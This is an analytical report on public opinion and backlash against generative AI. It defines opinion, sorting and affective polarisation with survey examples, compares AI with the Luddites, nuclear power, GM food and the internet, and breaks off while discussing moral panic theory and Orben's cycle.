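# Public backlash against generative AI: how it compares with earlier technologies, and whether it is polarising society

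## What counts as a backlash, and what counts as polarisation

Generative AI is artificial intelligence that produces text, images, sound, video or computer code on request. Its best-known kind is the large language model (LLM), a program that developers train on very large amounts of text so that it can write and answer in ordinary language. Generative AI reached the wider public on 30 November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on an LLM. OpenAI (2022) offered it free as a research preview and acknowledged in the announcement that it sometimes gave answers that sounded right but were wrong. Two months later ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users, and by February 2026 it had 900 million weekly users.

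Public opinion of AI has become more negative, especially in the United States, where most surveys now find more people negative than positive about it. Commentators describe a backlash and a public splitting into supporters and opponents of AI. Whether they are right depends largely on what they mean by "backlash" and "polarised".

The word "AI" is also ambiguous. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) argue in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* that it can refer to a method, a product, an infrastructure or an imagined future machine, and that speakers switch between these meanings without saying so. In public discussion it mostly means LLMs and chatbots, but protesters carry posters of killer robots and surveillance cameras as well as figures for the water that chatbots use. Two people who tell a pollster they are against AI may therefore be against different things.

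### Disliking, opposing and acting

A backlash is widespread opposition that people express in words or acts, such as protests, votes, boycotts or refusal to use the technology. Vandalism by a few people does not qualify, and neither does private distaste among many people who keep using chatbots. Survey answers are a borderline case, because respondents express a view but only when asked.

Disliking a technology, opposing it and acting against it are different, and people often do one without the others. A translator may dislike chatbots but think the law should not restrict them. A householder may use one every day but want the council to refuse a nearby data centre (a building full of computers, here ones that train and run AI models). *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation,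 notes that what people think of something differs from how they feel about it, and that neither translates directly into what they do. Its database holds about 1,800 questions that researchers asked the public between 2014 and 2023. The vast majority concern what people think, so the evidence on how they feel and act is much thinner, at least for those years.

Since then, such acts have multiplied. Luccioni and LaCroix list temporary halts to data-centre building in San Francisco, New York State and Thailand, street protests in India, Britain and France, and students booing any mention of AI at graduation ceremonies. In the most extreme cases, activists threw acid-filled balloons at a data centre under construction in Amsterdam and vandalised Mila, an AI research institute in Montréal. These acts are too different to add up into one measure of backlash. Booing takes a student almost no effort,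 whereas a moratorium takes months of meetings and the consent of officials. Residents who push for a moratorium may also be concerned about land and electricity and have no objection to chatbots.

Political scientists sometimes define "backlash" more narrowly. In *Conceptualising backlash politics*, Alter and Zürn require three things: an aim of returning to some earlier state of society, goals or tactics that break with the usual ones, and entry into mainstream debate. Much opposition to AI would fail the first requirement. Someone who wants labels on AI-made pictures, for example, is not asking to return to a time before them. The broader definition is better for comparing AI with earlier technologies because it includes shoppers who avoid a product as well as movements that want it gone. Under either definition, Alter and Zürn's account of how backlashes end is useful: a backlash may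 peter out, bring about the return it sought, or leave behind a new and lasting division.

A loud reaction is weak evidence of such a division. At the start of 2026 the developers of the social network Bluesky released Attie, an LLM-powered tool for building personal feeds, and it soon became the second-most-blocked account on the network. News reports attributed this to an anti-AI user base. For *Okay, I've Actually Softened My Take on This*, Mahinpei, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) then interviewed 20 people who use Bluesky or Mastodon, a similar network, about seven uses of generative AI, including correcting a post's spelling, making a picture to go with it and summarising a feed. The interviewees accepted some uses under some conditions and rejected others, and the same person weighed things differently from one case to the next, so they did not divide into supporters and opponents.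 Interviews with 20 volunteers cannot show how common such reasoning is, but they do show that a label like "anti-AI" can hide it.

### Opinion polarisation

Opinion polarisation means that people's views cluster at the two ends of a scale, with few in the middle. DiMaggio, Evans and Bryson (1996) set out the standard treatment in *Have American's Social Attitudes Become More Polarized?*, during an earlier period of worry about American "culture wars". They distinguish polarisation from incivility, which concerns how people disagree rather than how far apart they are, and from the balance between those who agree and those who disagree.

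To illustrate the last point, suppose a pollster asks 100 people to rate the effect of AI on society from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). The usual measure of spread is the variance, which is the average of the squared distances between each answer and the mean. Here are three possible results.

| Where the 100 people stand | Mean | Variance | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 at point 1, 40 at 2, 30 at 3 | 2 | 0.6 | −1.33 |
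| 50 at point 2, 50 at 4 | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| 50 at point 1, 50 at 5 | 3 | 4 | −2 |

In the top row, 70 people give a negative answer and nobody gives a positive one. Sixty people are one point from the mean and 40 are on it, so the variance is 60/100, or 0.6. Most of these people share a dislike. In the bottom row, everybody is two points from the mean, so the variance is 4, the highest the scale allows. The mean is a neutral 3, although nobody is neutral. A public can therefore be mostly hostile without being polarised, and we cannot tell whether people are polarised from a poll that reports only the share of negative answers.

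The same holds for change over time. If all 100 people in the top row had scored one point higher a few years earlier, the mean would have fallen from 3 to 2 while the variance stayed at 0.6, so opinion would have become more negative without becoming more divided.

Kurtosis, in the last column, is DiMaggio and colleagues' measure of shape. It is the average fourth power of the distances from the mean, divided by the square of the variance, minus 3. A bell curve scores 0, and two separate peaks approach −2. The middle and bottom rows score alike because both have two clean peaks, but the bottom row has a higher variance because its peaks are farther apart. Kurtosis can mislead on a short scale. The shared dislike scores −1.33, almost the same as the −1.3 for a very different shape, an even spread of 20 people at each of the five points. DiMaggio and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing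 a question only with itself in other years. A single survey doesn't allow that comparison, so it helps to look at the bars as well.

The rule about majorities has one exception, which matters because polls so often offer only two answers. The variance of answers to a yes-or-no question depends only on how they split. With "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1, a 50–50 result has a variance of 0.25 and a 70–30 result 0.21. Mild and fervent opponents are counted the same, so a near-even split could come from two furious camps or from people who hardly mind either way.

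### Sorting

Sorting means that views on one matter line up with party or another existing divide, such as age or education, whether or not the views are extreme. The usual measure is the gap between group averages. Take the 50 people at point 2 and the 50 at point 4, and suppose that half of the 100 belong to each of two parties. If everyone in one party is at 2 and everyone in the other is at 4, the gap is 2. If each party is evenly split between the two points, both average 3 and the gap is 0. The variance across all 100 people is 1 in both cases, so a country can go from unsorted to fully sorted without any change in the overall spread of opinion.

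Fiorina (2024) argues in *Once More Unto the Breach* that something close to this happened in the United States. Over half a century, the proportions of Americans who call themselves liberal, moderate or conservative barely changed, and moderates remained the largest group, but liberals gathered in the Democratic Party and conservatives in the Republican. Other political scientists think the middle has shrunk. The distinction holds even if they are right, because Fiorina also gives cases of the reverse. In the late 1960s, the country was deeply divided but the parties were not sorted. The Democrats were the party of both the protesters against the Vietnam War and the police and construction workers who beat them up.

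A public that shares a dislike of AI can still be sorted by party. If one party contains the 30 people at point 1 and half of those at point 2, and the other contains everyone else in the top row, the party averages are 1.4 and 2.6. With that gap of 1.2, a newspaper could fairly report a sharp partisan divide over AI, even though nobody views it favourably.

### Affective polarisation

Affective polarisation is dislike and distrust of the people on the other side, rather than disagreement with their views. Iyengar, Sood and Lelkes, in *Affect, Not Ideology*, proposed studying it as an alternative to the long argument over how extreme Americans' policy views had become. The usual measure is the "feeling thermometer" of the American National Election Study, a long-running academic survey. Interviewers ask people to rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), with 50 meaning no particular feeling.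 Researchers then subtract each person's rating of the other party from their rating of their own. Somebody who rates their own party 70 and the other 30 scores 40.

By this measure, *The Origins and Consequences of Affective Polarization in the United States* (Iyengar, Lelkes and colleagues, 2019) puts the average gap at about 23 degrees in 1978 and 41 in 2016. Almost all of the rise came from colder ratings of the other party. The same review describes an experiment in which people chose between two school-leavers for a scholarship. About four in five Democrats and Republicans picked the applicant from their own party, and the chance of their picking an applicant from the other party who had better grades never rose above 30%. The reviewers stress that none of this requires extreme opinions.

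*Americans' views of the opposite party have declined even further* (Good Authority, 2025) reports that the average rating of the opposite party in face-to-face and telephone interviews fell from 48 in 1978 to 26 in 2024. The article warns against interpreting a low rating as hatred. Respondents may be thinking of party leaders and activists rather than their neighbours.

Affective polarisation is also harder to identify with AI, because the sides are not parties and may not be groups at all. Britain's referendum on leaving the European Union suggests how an opinion can become a group identity. Hobolt, Leeper and Tilley note in *Divided by the Vote* (2020) that before the 2015 election, fewer than one Briton in ten named the EU among the country's two most important issues. Within a few years, "Leaver" and "Remainer" had become important identities, and the hostility between them matched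 that between party supporters. They argue that a shared opinion is not enough to produce this kind of division. People must also identify with their side, think better of its members than of the other side's, and let their membership affect how they judge unrelated matters such as the state of the economy. The evidence for affective polarisation over AI would therefore be how people who use AI and people who refuse to use it rate each other, not how they rate AI or AI companies.

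### Four tests for irreconcilable blocs

DiMaggio and colleagues study polarisation because they expect it to make centrist groups rarer and to foster groups with "distinctive, irreconcilable policy preferences". Irreconcilable is a strong word. For people for and against AI to deserve it, four things would have to be true:

- Views stand at the two ends of the scale, with few people between them.
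- They line up with party or with some other existing divide.
- Each side dislikes and distrusts the people on the other.
- People refuse to change their minds, whatever evidence or argument they meet.

Any one of these on its own leaves room for a settlement. Where most people stand in the middle, politicians can build a majority there even if the parties lean different ways. Where views are extreme but unsorted, people who oppose each other on one issue can be allies on the next. DiMaggio and colleagues imagine a country where everybody takes an extreme position on every issue but chooses the side by tossing a coin. They think the result would be gridlock, not civil strife. People who disagree sharply but do not despise one another can bargain. Even hostile camps may dissolve if their members respond to events, which is why the last test matters so much. Iyengar (2024), in *Fear and Loathing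 in American Politics*, illustrates a failure to respond with Donald Trump's polling, which improved straight after several criminal indictments.

Sorting is probably the hardest of the four to defend as a strict requirement, at least if it is measured only by party. The Leave and Remain camps cut across the British parties, though Hobolt and colleagues argue that they drew on existing divisions of age and education. A bloc for or against AI might also form along divisions such as these, and a comparison of party averages would miss it.

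### Random samples and opt-in panels

Most of the evidence for these tests comes from surveys, whose reliability depends partly on how the pollster found the respondents. In a probability sample, the pollster draws people at random from the whole population, so everyone has a known chance of selection. Researchers can therefore calculate the likely error, which is about three percentage points either way for a simple random sample of 1,000. They still have to adjust the results because many of the people selected do not reply.

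An opt-in panel consists of people who signed up to answer surveys, usually online and for a small reward. The polling company YouGov, for instance, has a pool of over a million British adults. It fills quotas from this pool, then weights the answers to match the population. For an American experiment reported in *Testing the Robustness of the ANES Feeling Thermometer Indicators of Affective Polarization* (Tyler and Iyengar, 2023), YouGov interviewed 1,639 panel members, who earned points they could exchange for gift cards. It matched them down to 1,000 by gender, age, race and education, and weighted the result to census data and past votes for president.

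This adjustment corrects only for traits that the company measures. It may miss comfort with computers, which is likely to be higher among people who answer online questionnaires for points than among those who would never join. An opt-in panel may therefore make the public look friendlier to AI than it is. Experiments are less affected because they compare randomly assigned groups within the same panel.

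Even when respondents are selected at random, the way they take a survey can affect their answers. In the American National Election Study, people who fill in the questionnaire themselves rate the opposite party about six to eight degrees colder than people who answer an interviewer. A pollster who moves from interviews to web forms can therefore record a drop in warmth even if nobody's feelings have changed.

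## Historical cases: machine-breaking, nuclear power, genetically modified food and the internet

Pollsters have surveyed samples of whole populations only since the 1930s. For earlier disputes over technology, historians rely on letters, newspapers, court records and informers' reports, which are much better evidence of who took part than of what everyone else thought. Evidence of wider opinion is weakest for the Luddites, the English machine-breakers of 1811 to 1816, whose name has become an insult for anyone who resists technology. Polling already existed when nuclear power, genetically modified food and the home computer arrived, so there is some record of public opinion about them.

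For each of the four cases, this section describes who opposed the technology, what they feared, what they did, how long they kept it up, whether political leaders took sides, and how the dispute ended.

### The machine-breakers

The Luddites were skilled textile workers in three parts of England, and their complaints differed from place to place. Randall (2006), in *Engines of Mischief*, argues that the shared name, taken from a mythical leader called Ned Ludd, obscures how local the disputes were. The disputes began in Nottinghamshire, where framework knitters made stockings and lace on hand-worked frames. Most knitters rented their frames by the week, and merchants called hosiers gave out the work and paid by the piece.

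The knitters accepted frames as such but objected to falling piece rates and to outsiders who crowded the trade by buying up frames to rent out. They also objected to a new use for the wide frame, a machine that had long made other goods without dispute. It produced flat cloth that could be cut up and sewn into stockings. These "cut-ups" took less skill than stockings knitted as a tube, so hosiers could give the work to women and apprentices with little training. Knitters thought cut-ups were shoddy and would ruin the trade, and claimed that a charter of Charles II entitled them to destroy the frames that made them. When Luddites forced their way into a hosier's house at Bulwell in November 1811, they smashed the wide frames and spared the ordinary ones.

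Events in Yorkshire were closer to the popular picture of men against machines. Croppers there finished woollen cloth with hand shears, and they expected the shearing frame to wipe out their trade. In 1809 Parliament had repealed the old laws regulating the industry. In Lancashire and Cheshire, cotton weavers who worked at home faced the steam-powered loom, which had just become profitable for coarse cloth. Hunger made matters worse, as the war with Napoleon had closed export markets and the harvests of 1810 and 1811 were poor.

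The first protests came in early 1811, when knitters in the village of Arnold removed the jack-wires from frames making cut-ups, which stopped the frames without damaging them. In March, after a demonstration in Nottingham, a crowd at Arnold broke 50 frames. The hosiers then recommended a return to the old prices for traditionally made stockings, and this held until the autumn, when trade worsened and attacks resumed. By the start of February 1812 the *Nottingham Journal* was reporting nearly a hundred broken frames in a week. The total passed 800, according to Knitting Together's *Luddite frame breaking*, a local history of the trade.

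The Yorkshire croppers were more military in style. After one band wrecked two workshops on 22 February 1812, its leader called the roll, and each man answered to a number instead of his name. By early April most small workshops had taken down their shearing frames or lost them. The large mills were harder to attack. At Rawfolds on 12 April the owner and a guard of soldiers fought off the croppers, two of whom died of their wounds. About two weeks later Luddites shot and killed another mill owner, William Horsfall, on his way home from market. In Lancashire, where there were also food riots at the time, rioters burned down a mill at Westhoughton that housed about 170 steam looms.

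Hobsbawm (1952), in *The machine breakers*, calls machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot" and traces it back more than a century before Ned Ludd. Knitters worked in scattered cottages and had no strike funds, so an employer could easily replace them if they went on strike, but nobody could work a broken frame. Hosiers were also vulnerable because they had so much money tied up in frames that stood in other people's houses. This explains machine-breaking well in the Midlands, where the knitters wanted concessions from their employers and sometimes got them, but less well in Yorkshire, where the croppers wanted the shearing frames gone altogether.

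The government sided with the owners and sent 12,000 troops, more than Wellington took to the Peninsula in 1808. Frame-breaking already carried a sentence of up to 14 years' transportation to a penal colony, and in early 1812 Parliament made it punishable by death, over the objections of Lord Byron and a few other peers. The town clerk of Nottingham warned that the change would backfire because his informants would not help to hang a man. He also complained that it was difficult to find a knitter who was not "heart and soul embarked in it", and small masters who feared the big mills often sympathised with the machine-breakers.

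Luddite violence had largely stopped in Nottinghamshire by the summer of 1812 and elsewhere by the end of that year. In January 1813, 17 men were hanged at York, according to The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd*. The reference publisher EBSCO attributes the decline partly to repression and partly to an improving economy, and I see no way to separate the two effects. Isolated attacks continued, including a raid on a lace factory at Loughborough in June 1816, which was probably the movement's largest act in the East Midlands, according to the University of Nottingham.

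The knitters had also petitioned Parliament in 1812 for a law to regulate their trade. A parliamentary committee heard their case, but the House of Lords rejected the bill that July. Machine-breaking had some local successes. A firm at Middleton, near Manchester, fought off two attacks and then announced that it would stop using its power looms, reportedly because nobody would insure them. Hobsbawm thinks the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in 1830 were the most effective machine-breakers, because the machines did not return on anything like the old scale. He also concedes that machine-breaking could not stop industrial capitalism as a whole.

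### Nuclear power

In the United States, opposition to nuclear power emerged in the 1960s among environmentalists who worried that power stations would warm the streams that cooled them. Fallout from weapons tests then raised questions about radioactive waste, and by the late 1970s opponents also feared a meltdown, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and melts. Even so, public support stayed well above 50% until 1979, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support*.

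Opponents of nuclear power came from most parts of society. *Nuclear reactions*, a policy journal article on the polls of the period, found that most demographic traits apart from sex made only a modest difference to people's views. The division between the public and scientific experts was more striking. Cohen and Lichter reported in *Nuclear Power* that most experts still strongly supported nuclear energy while the public was turning against it.

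Much of the protest against nuclear power took place at planned reactor sites. In 1975 local farmers and winegrowers, joined by students, occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl in West Germany, and the reactor was never built. Police arrested about 1,400 people at Seabrook in New Hampshire in 1977, but a reactor there began operating in 1990. Opponents also won a referendum in Austria in 1978, when voters decided by 50.5% to 49.5% not to start up a finished plant at Zwentendorf, which has never run. Swedes voted in 1980 on three versions of an eventual phase-out, and Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987.

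American polls show in more detail how an accident changes opinion. On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, with no apparent harm to anyone's health. *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*, from the research institute Resources for the Future, draws on more than forty polls from the following months. Before the accident, supporters of building more plants led opponents by 26 percentage points in the Harris poll. The lead fell to 1 point straight afterwards and recovered to 19 by August. It disappeared in October, when a government commission published its findings, and was back to 12 by January 1980.

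People seem to have interpreted the Three Mile Island accident according to what they already believed. Supporters of nuclear power could point out that nobody was hurt and the emergency systems worked, and opponents could say that only luck had prevented a catastrophe. Some of the shift in opinion also came before the accident. By October 1978, Harris polling already found people opposed to a nuclear plant in their own community by 56% to 35%, and a poll soon after the accident found almost no change.

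The Resources article suggests that the accident polarised opinion, but its figures are weak evidence of that. The share of people who called themselves neutral towards the anti-nuclear movement fell nine points from 44% in a year. Sympathisers gained four points and the unsympathetic only half a point, so many of the lost neutrals joined neither side. Only 15 to 20% wanted every plant closed permanently. Across twelve questions that linked new plants to safety, opposition varied by as much as 40 points depending on how much reassurance the wording offered, which suggests that many people had not firmly made up their minds.

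The reactor explosion at Chernobyl, in what was then Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986 did more lasting damage. In *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, the sociologist Eugene Rosa describes American opinion as strongly favourable before Three Mile Island, ambivalent after it and firmly opposed after Chernobyl. In March 1999, 60% of Americans opposed building more plants and 26% favoured it. Even as a way of dealing with the pollution that causes climate change, 55% opposed nuclear power and 42% favoured it.

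Support for nuclear power looks different when the question is about using it rather than building more plants. Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* reports that 57% of Americans favoured its use in 1994, eight years after Chernobyl. Views were evenly divided in 2001, support reached 62% in 2010, and opponents have been a majority only once, in 2016. By 2025 support was back at 61%. Both series may be right, since someone can want existing plants to keep running without wanting new ones.

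Opposition to new nuclear plants has also fallen, but a majority of Americans still don't want one nearby. Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) reports that a record 46% want the country to put more emphasis on nuclear power, while 53% oppose a plant in their own area, down from 63% in 2001. Of those who want more emphasis on nuclear power, 71% would accept a plant near them. Some of the new demand comes from technology companies that need electricity for AI data centres, which have since become the subject of local votes themselves.

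Republicans and Democrats disagree about nuclear power, though less than about other forms of energy. Pew Research Center found that 69% of Republicans and 52% of Democrats favoured expanding it, a gap of 17 points, compared with 50 points for coal mining. Support among Democrats had risen by 15 points since 2020, and Republican support had also risen. Opinion can therefore shift in the same direction in both parties even when they disagree.

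Orders for new reactors recovered more slowly than public opinion did. Rosa noted that nobody had placed one in the United States since 1978. In Europe, the dispute had opposite outcomes in France, which still gets most of its electricity from nuclear power, and Germany, which shut its last reactors in 2023.

### Genetically modified food

Genetically modified (GM) food comes from plants or micro-organisms whose genes scientists have altered, for example to help a crop resist a disease. In Britain, shops sold cheese made with the help of modified yeast in the early 1990s, and two supermarket chains introduced a GM tomato paste in 1995–96. Consumers at first received both fairly well, according to *The 'Great GM Food Debate'* (Durant and Lindsey, 2000), a study for the British Parliament's science office.

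In March 1996 the British government announced that a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, had probably come from cattle with BSE ("mad cow disease"). The announcement damaged public confidence in official assurances about food. Later that year North American soya and maize began to arrive with GM and ordinary crops mixed together, so shoppers could no longer easily avoid the GM kind. Neither event had anything to do with whether the modified crops were safe, but people were hearing assurances about them from institutions they now trusted less.

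Opponents of GM food included environmental and consumer groups, organic farmers, the Prince of Wales and a group of 100 chefs and food writers. Their fears included harm to health and wildlife and the power of multinational companies. In August 1998 the scientist Arpad Pusztai claimed on television that GM potatoes had harmed the immune systems of rats. On 12 February 1999 *The Guardian* published a letter from scientists supporting him, and GM food led the national press and broadcast news for the next eight to ten days. Greenpeace dumped four tonnes of GM soya outside the prime minister's residence.

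Durant and Lindsey's analysis of the newspapers found that political reporters wrote about a third of the news stories over the whole period and science correspondents a tenth. Tone differed mainly between papers that campaigned against GM food and those that did not, rather than between the popular and the serious press. The campaigning papers included the right-wing *Daily Mail* and the left-leaning *Guardian*.

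British political leaders took sides on GM food, but their positions cut across the usual left-right divide. The Conservative opposition demanded a moratorium, and the Labour prime minister, Tony Blair, refused, though some of his own MPs had doubts. Food companies settled the immediate question by withdrawing GM ingredients, regardless of the government's position.

Several other European governments went further. From about 1998 or 1999 the European Union in effect stopped approving new GM products. When the Commission proposed rules that would let approvals resume, five of the 15 member states objected, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Regulating 'Frankenfoods'*. The halt ended in 2004, but acceptance did not follow. The European Commission's *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010* (2010), a survey of 30,800 people in 32 countries, gives the share of people with an opinion who thought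 GM food should be encouraged:

| Country | 1996 | 1999 | 2002 | 2005 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 66% | 58% | 61% | 53% | 35% |
| United Kingdom | 52% | 37% | 46% | 35% | 44% |
| Greece | 49% | 21% | 26% | 14% | 10% |
| France | 43% | 28% | 28% | 23% | 16% |
| Austria | 22% | 26% | 33% | 24% | 23% |

Britain had the most heated public dispute over genetically modified food, yet by 2010 it had the highest support of any country in the survey. In France and Greece, support had fallen by more than half since 1996. The intensity of a media controversy is evidently a poor guide to how long opposition will last.

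National laws tended to match public opinion. Six member states, including France, Germany and Greece, banned GM crops, and support in most of them was among the lowest in Europe. Spain and the Czech Republic, which grew GM crops, were among the more favourable. The survey team suggests a link between policy and attitudes, but the figures can't show which came first. In 2015 the EU gave member states a formal right to opt out of growing GM crops, so the rules now differ within Europe as well as between Europe and the rest of the world.

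Americans had the same technology but no comparable revolt. By about 2000, more than half of the US soybean crop and over 70% of the cotton came from GM seed, according to *More than a Food Fight* in Issues in Science and Technology. The researchers Lynch and Vogel found little evidence of a broad consumer backlash in the United States, the trade publication Just Food reported. They attributed this to the absence of a BSE scandal and to a much larger biotechnology industry that could defend the products, with 153,000 employees to the EU's 39,000. The comparison suggests that people's reactions depended on the setting as well as the food, but two cases that differ in several ways cannot show which difference mattered most.

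European opposition was also narrower than it looked. The Commission's survey measures optimism by subtracting the share of people who expect a technology to make life worse from the share who expect it to improve life, leaving out those with no view. For biotechnology as a whole, the British score fell from 53 in 1991 to 5 in 1999 but had returned to 50 by 2005. Europeans also supported some GM crops more than others. An apple with a disease-resistance gene from another apple had 55% support, against 33% for one with a gene from a bacterium or an animal. Some of the objection was moral, because people felt the food was unnatural, but the apple result shows that even this varied with the source of the gene.

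### The home computer and the internet

Computers caused worry and some bitter disputes, mostly over jobs, but no mass movement against them. In 1986 Rupert Murdoch's newspaper company moved production to a computerised plant at Wapping in London and dismissed more than 5,000 striking print workers, who picketed the plant for a year and lost. Like the croppers, they were skilled workers whose work a machine could now do. Politicians were far less sympathetic to them than fellow trade unionists were, and few people outside the printing industry treated the dispute as a reason to avoid computers.

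By the time the internet reached ordinary homes in the 1990s, the fears had moved to privacy, pornography and children. US politicians broadly agreed on how to protect children from online pornography, and in June 1995 the Senate voted 84 to 16 to restrict indecent material online. The measure became law the next year, but in 1997 the Supreme Court struck down its main provisions because they violated freedom of speech. Congress had wanted to make the internet safe for children, and hardly any members wanted to stop people using it. Some psychologists see episodes like this as part of a cycle in which alarm moves from one new medium to the next.

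The European surveys found mostly favourable opinions of computers. The optimism index for computers and information technology stayed at around 80 from 1991 to 2005 and had dipped slightly by 2010. That year, 77% of Europeans expected computers to improve life and 11% expected them to make it worse. For nuclear power, 39% expected it to improve life and 39% expected it to make life worse. The survey team suggests that people had got used to computers and come to take them for granted.

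I would be cautious about those numbers. The question was about "computers and information technology" in general over the next 20 years, so someone who expected computers to improve life but worried about what their children saw online would count as an optimist. The series is also European and starts in 1991, when many people had already used a computer at work. Still, 80 is a very high score, and it held while the internet spread from a small minority to most of the population.

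The home computer may have avoided a revolt partly because people could take it up when it suited them. Its benefits went to the person who bought it, and nobody had to live next to it, as some people did with nuclear reactors. Shoppers in 1999 saw little benefit to themselves in GM soya and could not easily tell which food contained it.

### The cases compared

| | Machine-breaking | Nuclear power | GM food | Computers and the internet |
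|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who opposed | Skilled textile workers, with much local sympathy | Environmentalists and residents near sites, at times a majority | Most Europeans with a view by 2010; far fewer active opponents in the US | Print unions, parents, privacy campaigners |
| What they feared | Lower pay, shoddy goods, the loss of a trade | Accidents, radiation, waste | Harm to health and nature, corporate power | Lost jobs, loss of privacy, harm to children |
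| What they did | Broke over 800 frames, burned mills, petitioned | Occupied sites, won referendums | Protested, campaigned in the press, pressed retailers | Went on strike, lobbied for legal limits |
| How long it lasted | Main wave 1811–12, isolated attacks to 1816 | From the 1960s to the present | From 1996, with support still low in 2010 | Separate disputes in the 1980s and 1990s |
| Did leaders take sides? | Yes, the government sided with owners | Yes, with moderate party gaps in the US | Yes, but across the usual party lines in Britain | Little; broad agreement on protecting children |
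| How it ended | Repression and better trade; the machines spread | US orders dried up, then support recovered; countries chose differently | National bans in Europe, mass planting in the US | Near-universal use |

These cases roughly match Alter and Zürn's three endings for a backlash. Luddism faded, Austria kept its finished reactor shut, and Europe was left with lasting differences over GM crops. How loud the opposition was at its height doesn't predict which ending followed. It took an army to suppress the Luddites, and their movement in Nottinghamshire ended within about 18 months, whereas opposition to GM food in France and Greece deepened for years after news coverage had faded.

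None of the cases comes close to meeting all four tests for irreconcilable blocs. Nuclear power had committed opponents, but they were a minority of 15 to 20% in 1979, and support has since risen among both Democrats and Republicans. GM food comes closer to meeting the test of refusal to change, at least in some countries, but support in Britain had recovered by 2010, which shows that opinion was not fixed even there. The cases provide the least evidence on personal hostility, because pollsters asked people about reactors and soya but seldom about one another. Horsfall's murder shows that there was real hatred between the sides in Yorkshire in 1812, but it was between particular workers and employers.

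Generative AI has something in common with each of the four cases. It threatens skilled trades, as the shearing frame did. It needs large data centres near people's homes, as nuclear power needed plants, and it turns up in products whose buyers didn't ask for it, as genetically modified ingredients did. It has also spread by individual choice, as the home computer did, but faster. Anyone who compares it with only one of these cases, whether to reassure people or to alarm them, is choosing which of these features matters.

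Cases like these are a biased sample because historians write about memorable fights. Hobsbawm thinks that nineteenth-century manufacturers exaggerated the riots to make themselves look heroic, and that resistance to machines was surprisingly weak. Few people know that printers accepted the power press after 1815 with little trouble, or that coal miners took up blasting without any important movement against it. A list of famous disputes leaves out technologies that workers and consumers quietly accepted, so it makes opposition look normal. These four cases can show that opposition may fade or last for decades, but we can't use them to estimate how likely either outcome is.

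Support for the Luddites is also hard to measure because nobody counted their sympathisers. The *Leeds Mercury* wrote that the "lower classes" generally looked on the Yorkshire attacks with complacency or even approval. The magistrates, who could get no one to talk, suspected much the same. But people may have kept quiet out of approval or fear, and the surviving records do not show which.

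## Is it a moral panic? Theories of recurring alarm and a test on ChatGPT

Some writers think the reaction to AI needs no special explanation, because people have greeted most new technologies with alarm and then got used to them. *Dream machine* (2026), a paper on AI and creative work, describes a predictable cycle in which established artists resist any tool that helps newcomers compete with them. Its main example is the synthesiser. Trained musicians and critics called the sound cold and inhuman, and a musicians' union saw a threat to session players' jobs, but the instrument later gave rise to techno, house and synth-pop. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* makes a similar argument about privacy. Portable cameras once alarmed people and then became ordinary, so some of today's worries about AI may fade too.

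*Generative AI as Support, Not Replacement, in Human-Centered Design* (2026) also treats an early backlash as normal but not meaningless. Its example is the "War on Telephone Poles" that *The New York Times* reported in 1889, when householders and shopkeepers sawed down poles or defended their pavements with rifles. Telephones spread anyway, but the complaint had some basis, because each telephone needed its own wire and a single pole sometimes carried hundreds of wires.

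The claim that AI repeats an old pattern can therefore mean only that people often object to new technologies at first, or that their objections are mistaken and will pass. Sociologists and psychologists have studied both claims for decades, mostly under the name "moral panic".

### The marks of a moral panic

A moral panic is a short-lived surge of shared alarm and hostility out of proportion to the threat. The classic study is by Cohen (1972), in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics*, on the British reaction to the Mods and Rockers, two youth groups who fought at seaside resorts in the 1960s. Editors, bishops and politicians treated the scuffles as a threat to society's values. Cohen called the targets of such a reaction "folk devils". Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, lists the five marks that the standard textbook, by the sociologists Goode and Ben-Yehuda, uses to recognise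 a panic:

- Concern: some event or conduct makes people anxious.
- Hostility: people turn against those they hold responsible.
- Consensus: the condemnation is broad and unified.
- Disproportion: people exaggerate the extent of the conduct or the danger it poses.
- Short life: the alarm erupts suddenly and may subside as quickly.

Garland thinks the textbook overlooks that people in a moral panic see the matter as one of right and wrong and treat it as a symptom of some wider decline. Universities' response to ChatGPT partly fit this description. According to Luccioni and LaCroix, commentators declared a crisis of academic integrity and blamed students' morals, when students were also responding to institutions that rewarded quick results and promoted AI while punishing its use.

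Concern and hostility about AI are common, but there is little consensus. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, and companies and governments promote them. AI companies also make poor folk devils. Cohen argues that a successful panic needs a "suitable enemy" with little power and little access to the media. After the racist murder of the London teenager Stephen Lawrence in 1993, an official inquiry condemned the police, but no full panic followed, partly because the police could deny or bypass the charges and had support from newspapers. AI companies have at least as many ways to defend themselves.

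A short life is doubtful too. Four years after ChatGPT's release, American opinion of AI is more negative than it was at the start.

Garland suggests that moral panics of the old kind have become rarer. In the early 1960s, a few newspapers and a fairly cohesive establishment could seem to speak for everybody. Since then, the people under attack have gained their own media, experts and defenders, so a campaign against them often turns into a "culture war", a conflict between social groups over whose way of life is better. *Social media and moral panics* adds that social media can increase hostility by making agitators more prominent and bringing like-minded people together.

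A classic moral panic unites most of the public against a small group, whereas a culture war sets large groups against each other. If AI is splitting society into opposing blocs, that is a reason to doubt that the reaction is a moral panic.

### Orben's cycle

In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), the psychologist Amy Orben asks why the same worries about technology keep coming back. The paper begins with Mary Preston, a paediatrician who studied hundreds of American children in 1941 and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. Many parents today would be happy for their children to listen to radio plays. Orben names the cycle after Sisyphus, whom the Greek gods condemned to push a boulder up a hill for ever, though it rolled back down each time.

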